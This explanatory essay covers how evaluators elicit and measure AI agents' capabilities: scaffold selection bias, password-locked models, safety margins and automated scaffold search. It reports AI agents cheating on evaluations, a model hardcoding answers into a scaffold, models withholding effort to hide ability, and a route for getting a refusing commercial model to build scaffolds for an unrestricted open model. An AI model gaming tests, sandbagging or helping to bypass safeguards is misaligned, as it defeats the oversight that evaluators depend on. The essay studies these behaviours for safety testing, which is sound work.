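Training a model better doesn't fix bugs in the tester's software, which make up a large part of METR's list of spurious failures. The unrecognised error code in the GAIA experiment was one such bug. Some of the bad habits also remain. In Codex, for example, GPT-5 offered help to a nonexistent user. Tradeoffs remain too, because the right balance differs between tasks.

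Reviewing transcripts has become more work. A run of 50 million tokens is far too long for a person to read in full, so testers need software to find the passages that matter. AISI has released a tool called Transect for this purpose. It helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Testers also have to spend more effort checking successes for cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. Xiaomi found that agentic training can itself encourage cheating. The International Network's recommendations include cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it. That conflicts with giving the agent the best available tools, so the tester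 has to judge for each task whether using the internet is part of the ability being tested or a way to look up the answer.

### Picking the winner on the test set

Suppose a tester tries five scaffolds on the same kind of test, with 100 tasks each, and every one of them has a true success rate of 50%. Luck will spread their scores out. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

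or five percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of five draws lies on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean. The expected score of the best scaffold is therefore

50% + 1.16 × 5% ≈ 56%

although no scaffold is better than any other. In about half of such experiments, at least one of the five will score 56% or more.

The excess grows with the number of scaffolds and shrinks with the number of tasks. These are the expected best scores when every scaffold's true rate is 50%:

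| Scaffolds tried | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 69% | 59% | 55% |

The excess in the top score is usually smaller in practice. When all scaffolds attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together without affecting which is highest. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the excess for five scaffolds and 100 tasks falls from about six points to three. The excess is also smaller when one scaffold really is better. If one has a true success rate of 60% and the other four have 50%, the expected top score is about 61%.

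An inflated score errs on the side of caution in a safety test, but it distorts comparisons between models. With 100 tasks and independent errors, a model tested with 20 scaffolds will appear more than six points better than an equally capable one tested with two. It also distorts the evidence on whether scaffolds still matter, because the best and worst of five equally good scaffolds will differ by almost 12 points on average, and a careless reader could mistake that difference for an elicitation gap. Some of the spread between Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries probably arose this way, though the effect should be smaller there because the entries shared the same tasks.

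The remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks (the development set) and score it on another (the test set). In the example, whichever scaffold wins on the development set has an expected score of 50% on the test set, which is the correct figure. Prompts and settings need the same split, since a tester may try dozens of variants without thinking of them as separate attempts. The International Network calls tuning on the tasks used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

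The guide suggests dividing the tasks three ways. Two to five are for examining the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% are for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% stay unseen until the end. The guide formally excludes agent evaluations, though it says that many of its practices apply to them. Agent tasks are expensive to build, and this division would leave few of them for the final score. Out of 100 tasks, about 25 would remain, giving a standard error of ten points. METR instead uses a small development set and a larger test set.

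A small development set can also lead a tester to choose the worse scaffold. If a tester compares two scaffolds with true success rates of 60% and 50% on 20 tasks, the worse one will score higher roughly one time in four. The final score will then be unbiased for the chosen scaffold but too low as an estimate of the model's best performance. When missing an ability would be worse than overstating it, a tester can still reasonably run several finalists on the test set, as long as the report says how many there were and gives all their scores.

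According to its testing policy, ARC Prize accepts a new high score for a system submitted by outsiders only if the system scores similarly on the public and semi-private task sets. The two scores must be within 3 points of each other for ARC-AGI-2 and within 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The wider limit reflects a known difference in difficulty between the two ARC-AGI-3 sets, but it also allows a fair amount of overfitting to go undetected.

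### Testing the elicitation method itself

Separate test tasks show whether a score is inflated, but not whether the tester has failed to elicit some of the model's ability, because nobody knows the most the model can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden ability they knew.

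Researchers trained a capable model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers otherwise. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. Its score with the password is a known ceiling, so an elicitation method can be judged by how much of the gap to that ceiling it closes without the password.

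Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked surprisingly well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Demonstrations from one group of problems also unlocked performance on other groups, even some that had a different password.

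The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With examples from a weaker model, the locked model did better than the weaker model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it saw. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in many cases. The model had to make reasonable attempts from the start, because reinforcement learning can't reward good answers that the model never produces.

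This is encouraging for testers who can fine-tune a model, but not for those who can only write prompts and scaffolds, because a model that withholds effort can defeat any test that relies on prompting alone. Testers may also lack good demonstrations when they matter most, which is when the model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

The experiments used small models, single answers and fairly light training to hide the ability, so they don't establish that one demonstration would unlock a 20-hour cyberattack. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that testers can't learn from fine-tuning how much tools and scaffolds would add. METR suggested, but did not require, putting a password-locked model through its whole procedure to check that the lock doesn't change the final score. This would be a valuable experiment for agents because it would test the scaffold, the budget and the sorting of failures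 together.

### What evaluators publish

ARC Prize labels the results from its two ARC-AGI-3 setups separately, publishes the configurations and lets readers replay each game. It leaves additional tools off by default and declares any it turns on. This is better practice than publishing a single ranking, because Astra's score depends heavily on the setup.

The statistics are weaker than the documentation. Each test was run only once, so readers can't tell how much a score would vary between runs. ARC Prize's policy also limits a run to $10,000, yet every semi-private run it published for Astra cost more than that. It does report the actual costs, which are more useful to readers than the limit.

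ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and joins the points for the same model at different levels of reasoning. AISI also publishes results at several token budgets. Such a curve shows whether a model was still improving when it reached the end of its budget, which cannot be seen from a single score.

METR gives a range with its estimates, and the range can be wide. It put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report discloses at the start that METR had received confidential information and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. Readers need to know this when deciding how far to trust an outside review, although it doesn't make the result wrong.

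Some researchers commit to a plan before they see any results. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Preregistration helped in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, where Starace's registered plan obliged him to disclose that he had left reasoning off. UK AISI asks its researchers to report elicitation attempts that failed as well as those that worked. Readers need to know about the failures to judge how hard the testers tried and how much the best score reflects selection.

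Most academic papers fall far short of this. *Frontier Lag* covers 18,574 papers, most of them published between 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and the two authors checked samples by hand. The audit compares the ability of the best model in each paper with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

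Among the 12,668 papers the audit could place on the scale, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date, and for those the audit assumes a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that give a date and can be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful work than the rest, but the difference is a reason for caution about the larger figure. The direction of the gap is much more certain, since the median stayed positive under every assumption the audit tested.

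The audit checked what was disclosed in the 4,766 papers whose full text it could obtain. Of the papers where prompting strategy applied, 71.9% reported it. Only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the papers on models that could reason before answering, 21.2% said whether reasoning was on, and of those on models that could use tools, 5.6% said whether tools were available. Only 1.18% reported every setting that applied to their model, though this share rose from 0.6% for papers from 2023 to 3% for papers from 2026.

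Missing details don't prove that elicitation was poor, and the audit did not rerun any tests to see whether the conclusions would change. Most of these papers also aren't agent evaluations. But agent evaluations have more settings that a paper can leave out, and small losses multiply. If nine settings each retain 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 63% remains. The audit acknowledges that this is a simplification, since more of one thing can make up for less of another. Still, it shows how a test can badly understate a model's capabilities without any single obvious mistake.

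### What a usable agent score must state

*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for papers on language models, and the International Network gives a long list of settings to record. For an agent, a reader needs at least the following:

- Whether the score is meant to compare models, predict performance in use or estimate a ceiling.
- The exact model version, the company that served it, the date of the test, the level of reasoning, and whether safeguards against misuse were on.
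- The scaffold and its version, with the full prompt and every tool, including internet access.
- What the scaffold kept from one step to the next, especially private reasoning, and what it did when the context window filled up.
- The limit on tokens, time or money, how many runs reached it, how many stopped early, and the scores at smaller budgets.
- The number of tasks, whether their solutions are public, and which tasks the testers used for tuning.
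- How many scaffolds and prompts the testers tried, including those that failed, and on which tasks they chose the winner.
- The number of runs per task, whether the score is an average or counts any success among several attempts, and the margin of error.
- Why the failed runs failed, and which runs the testers repeated, rescored or threw out for cheating.
- Who had the right to review or change the report before publication.

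## Allowing for what later scaffolds will bring out

A developer usually tests a model before release, and people go on building scaffolds for it afterwards. A score that was accurate on the day of the test can therefore be too low a year later, even though the model hasn't changed. Testers can allow for this with a *safety margin*, an amount they add to the measured score before comparing it with the level they consider dangerous. If that level is D and the margin is m, the model passes only when

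s + m < D

The margin has to cover the elicitation gap at the time of the test, plus whatever later scaffolds add to the best reachable score. If agentic training closes that gap, the margin can shrink by the same amount. The allowance for later scaffolds can shrink only if new kinds of scaffold also add little to well-trained models, and testers can't establish that by trying existing scaffolds.

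In its 2024 study, METR gave two reasons for a margin. The developer may improve the agent before the next round of tests, and malicious or reckless outsiders may do the same, particularly if they steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produced).

### How large a margin?

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy built a margin into its definition of success. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023).

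If a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds about half the time, the rule allows for a scaffold that multiplies the odds of success by nine, which is the change from 10% to 50%. That allowance is generous compared with most results so far. METR's 2024 scaffolds multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.4, and the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA multiplied them by 3.3. But the rule offers no protection on a task the model never completes in the test. GPT-4.1 solved none of the longest AgentSynth tasks in a minimal loop and 10% of them with Agent S3.

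METR set its margin differently when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, then projected about six months ahead, allowing for uncertainty in both that measurement and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. The 97.5th percentile of the projection was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold or survive on its own outside human control, the two dangers it was considering.

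This margin covers new models as well as new scaffolds, so it is larger than scaffolds alone would require. It also depends on what the developer tells the evaluator. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. Such an assurance covers only what the developer already knows. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety treats the right amount of elicitation effort as an open question. Until developers settle it, they can't say how much of the gap the margin has to cover.

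### Scaffolds measured in training compute

Percentage points are an awkward unit for a margin, because the same scaffold may add two points on one benchmark and thirty on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed training compute as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and a scaffold raises its score to p*. Now let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches p* without the scaffold. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

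CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that, on this benchmark, the scaffold is worth as much as training with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues' best estimate for a scaffold is for LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions and returns to the promising ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, which puts the gain from LATS above 10. But LATS also used about 80 times the usual compute per problem, because it tried five options at each of up to eight steps and called the model twice per option.

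On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the estimate was about 400. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 15 points there, and LATS led a ReAct agent by 39, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives

10^(39/15) ≈ 400

A line through two data points is weak support for such a large estimate, which Davidson and colleagues call very uncertain. Across all the improvements they surveyed, including fine-tuning and better prompts, most gains were above 5 and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

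These figures describe models from before large-scale agentic training, so they are a poor guide to the margin a 2026 model needs. C′ also doesn't exist for many agent tasks, because a bare model can't run code or open a web page however much compute went into training it. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs instead. A high gain can also mean that extra training helps little on the benchmark, rather than that the scaffold helps a lot.

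### Models that design scaffolds

In 2023 people wrote most scaffolds by hand, but models can now do much of this work. Typically, a strong model reads a scaffold's code and the records of its runs, rewrites the code, tests the new version and repeats the process.

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-built scaffolds leave a lot of ability unused. It compares five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks, while the five together solved 184. Only 52 were solved by all five. The paper treats the 37 tasks that the best scaffold missed but another solved as ability that a better scaffold could recover.

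Some of the 37 tasks were surely solved by luck, since five attempts in a single scaffold would also solve more tasks than one attempt. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, always in the same scaffold, and used the tests to pick out a successful attempt. The average score rose 14 points, from 67.6% to 82.0%, while the five scaffolds in *ReCreate* together gained 12 points over the best single one. The benchmarks and models differ, but repeated attempts could plausibly account for most of the 37 tasks. METR made a similar composite by taking the best agent's result on each task. It got a time horizon of about 10 hours and warned that the method favours whichever agent was luckiest.

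Hao and colleagues' own system is better evidence that models can design useful scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 improved scaffolds for GPT-5 mini, usually using about 20 practice tasks per domain. GPT-5 mini then averaged 66.2% on unseen tasks, compared with 60.1% for the best human-designed method. The human designs were simple prompting methods, so the result doesn't show that a model can design better scaffolds than Codex or Claude Code. When GPT-5 mini designed the scaffolds itself, they mostly failed to beat the human designs.

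One fault they describe is typical of those such a search can fix. Agents repairing software often committed their changes before submitting, which left the scoring program with an empty patch. METR would call this a spurious failure. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than two points.

*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search against commercial products. The search starts from a benchmark's own reference agent and keeps every version it tries. At each step it picks one of the five best versions, favouring those with high scores and those it has rarely revised, and a coding agent rewrites it. After 15 attempts, the version that scored best on about 100 validation tasks is tested on about 200 unseen ones. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.6% to 69.5%, compared with 64.8% for Codex, the best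 hand-built product.

Hong and colleagues repeated the search with the larger GPT-5.4 on three of the benchmarks, which cover customer service (TAU2), everyday tasks across several apps (AppWorld) and online shopping (WebShop):

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini, original scaffold | GPT-5.4 mini, after search | GPT-5.4, original scaffold | GPT-5.4, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2 | 64.0% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 88.1% |
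| AppWorld | 72.0% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| WebShop | 47.8% | 69.5% | 56.3% | 71.7% |

The average gain falls from 16 points for the smaller model to 9 for the larger, as predicted, but this pattern doesn't hold on every benchmark. On TAU2, the search multiplied the odds of success by 2.5 for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. On AppWorld, the larger model gained more, with its odds multiplied by 2.1 compared with 1.6 for the smaller. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites another study in which the strongest models gained less from scaffold updates than mid-tier ones.

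The table also allows a rough compute-equivalent comparison for recent models. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 mini in its improved scaffold beats GPT-5.4 in the original one, so improving the scaffold raises the score more than switching to the larger model does. On the other two benchmarks, it raises the score slightly less. Calculating a CEG would require the training compute of both models, which OpenAI hasn't published. Small models are also often trained using larger ones, so compute may not be the only difference.

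### Do the gains last?

A scaffold may do well on a benchmark only because it fits that benchmark's quirks. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided the gains from automated search into three parts. To measure overfitting, they disabled any shortcuts they could find in the new scaffold and recorded how far the score fell. To measure the effect of extra computing, they gave the original scaffold the same budget as the new one. The remaining gain was an upper limit on general improvement.

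They found significant gains in 21 of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computing 14%. In one case the search produced a perfect score on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. The scaffold never called the model. Claude Opus 4.8, which designed it, had written a program with the objects' likely locations built in.

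When Opus 4.8 redesigned its own scaffold, it gained 49 points on a set of mathematics questions, all of it through overfitting. It gained nothing on SWE-bench Verified and a little on a test of creative associations, where three quarters of the gain came from extra computing. So very little of the improvement could have been general for the strongest model in the study. That fits the prediction, but Ding and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 with only one search method.

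Wang and colleagues also found reason to doubt scaffold search on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the search had no access to the tests, the scaffolds it produced averaged 67.4%, slightly below the original's 68.2%. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Making five attempts in the original scaffold and letting the model choose among its answers gave 72.3%, so a tester with a fixed budget would have done better to use it on repeated attempts than on search.

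Hong and colleagues' gains are harder to dismiss. The team measured the gains on unseen tasks, and GPT-5.4 cost slightly less per task in the new scaffolds (21 cents on average) than in the original ones (23 cents), so extra computing can't explain the improvement. But the unseen tasks came from the same benchmarks as the practice tasks, so a shortcut that works on the practice tasks may well work on the unseen ones too.

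Results are mixed on whether scaffolds help with tasks they were not developed on. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold developed on Terminal-Bench raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 5.9 points. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that a scaffold developed on three system-optimisation tasks also helped with similar tasks and with a different model, but brought no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

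Wang and colleagues did find a large benefit on the long games of ARC-AGI-3, where adapting the scaffold to each game did 80% better than using the same budget for repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold. They attribute this to the games' unfamiliar rules, detailed feedback and room for improvement. A margin based on coding scores, to which search adds little, could therefore be far too small for an unfamiliar task.

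### Cheaper for testers and for everyone else

Automated search makes thorough elicitation affordable. Hong and colleagues tested 15 candidate scaffolds for GPT-5.4 on about 100 tasks, five times each, or roughly 7,500 runs per benchmark. At 21 cents each, those runs cost about $1,600, not counting the model that writes the scaffolds. By comparison, METR once needed two to three engineer-weeks to tune scaffolds for two models. A tester who runs such a search before release can replace part of the margin for later scaffolds with a measurement.

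Anyone else can run the same search after release. The tester's main advantage is a good scoring program, which the search needs to tell better scaffolds from worse ones. Someone attacking computer systems can often see whether an attempt worked, but someone planning laboratory work may wait weeks to find out.

Later users will benefit mainly from having better models to design their scaffolds. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked five models to improve deliberately crude scaffolds and scored the results on hidden tasks. On OfficeQA, one of their four benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 closed 63% of the gap between the starting score and 100%, while GPT-5.6 Terra closed 14% with the same coding software. Since models differ this much as designers, a search for better scaffolds in 2026 can't establish what scaffold a 2027 model will be able to build for a 2026 model.

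Researchers also don't know what makes a good designer. In *ReCreate*, results worsened most when the designer couldn't read full records of earlier runs. Ursekar and colleagues found that designers rarely studied failures in detail and that those who did gained no more than the others. More research on this could quickly improve the searches, which is another reason to be wary of a small margin.

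### Do today's models hold a large reserve?

Whether a small margin is enough depends on how much unused ability current models have, and researchers disagree about this.

The best argument that models have a large reserve of untapped ability is that companies put most of their effort elsewhere. They move on to the next model long before they have explored the last one, and people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only after its release. Companies have also concentrated training on profitable work. METR noted in 2025 that agents could solve hour-long programming tasks and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Some of that difference may be ability that nobody has tried hard to bring out. Nobody in 2023 could have listed the techniques of 2026, so our inability to name a missing technique today is weak evidence that none remain.

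The strongest argument on the other side is that reinforcement learning is itself elicitation, on a scale no outside team can match. It should already have brought out most of the capability that is easy to reach, at least on tasks like those used in training. This also suggests a way to set a margin for other tasks. Testers could assume that, with better elicitation, a model would do messy work as well as it does the coding it was trained on. If even that level of performance isn't dangerous, they don't need to know how much capability is still untapped. But it is hard to decide which coding task is as difficult as a given piece of laboratory work.

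One way to test the two views is to give an old model the best scaffold available and see whether it catches up with a newer one. Claude Opus 4.5 did not catch up with Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. Its best listed result in any scaffold was 80.9%, while Opus 5 later reached 97.0% in *mini-swe-agent*, although memorised answers may have helped. Simple scaffolds also scored much closer to elaborate ones on this benchmark than Pimpale and colleagues had forecast.

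Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest the opposite. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4% when Schema supplied a method for learning the rules. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% in the standard setup, though on different games. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore still had a great deal of unused ability on these games after extensive agentic training. The amount of unused ability seems small on work that resembles the training tasks and can be very large elsewhere. Most of the dangerous abilities have had far less elicitation effort than coding, so a tester has little basis for assuming that the amount is small there too.

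### Interfaces and open weights

A developer that offers a model only through an interface can watch for dangerous improvements and respond to them. Davidson and colleagues suggest analysing the model's inputs and outputs, and limiting features or access when someone appears to be enhancing it dangerously. With good monitoring, the margin only has to last until the developer notices the problem and acts.

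The interface restricts retraining much more than it restricts scaffold design. Hong and colleagues' method doesn't change the model's weights, so it works just as well through an interface. An attacker could also develop a scaffold on harmless practice tasks that resemble the real goal, which would make this work hard to spot.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, retrain it and run it where the developer can't see. In 2024 METR could fine-tune models only through OpenAI's service, and it thought that full access to the weights might allow substantially better results. Xiao and colleagues later raised the open model GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench by 28 points by fine-tuning it on 78 demonstrations. Tests of open-weight models should therefore include fine-tuning, because a margin based on scaffolds alone would miss such gains.

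People can also combine an open-weight model with a commercial one. A leading commercial model might refuse to help with an attack but agree to write an ordinary-looking scaffold for a weaker open model that has no such restrictions. As commercial models improve, the scaffolds available for every open model already released would improve too. Developers can't withdraw an open model if a later test is worrying, so the margin they allow has to cover improvements for as long as people use the model.
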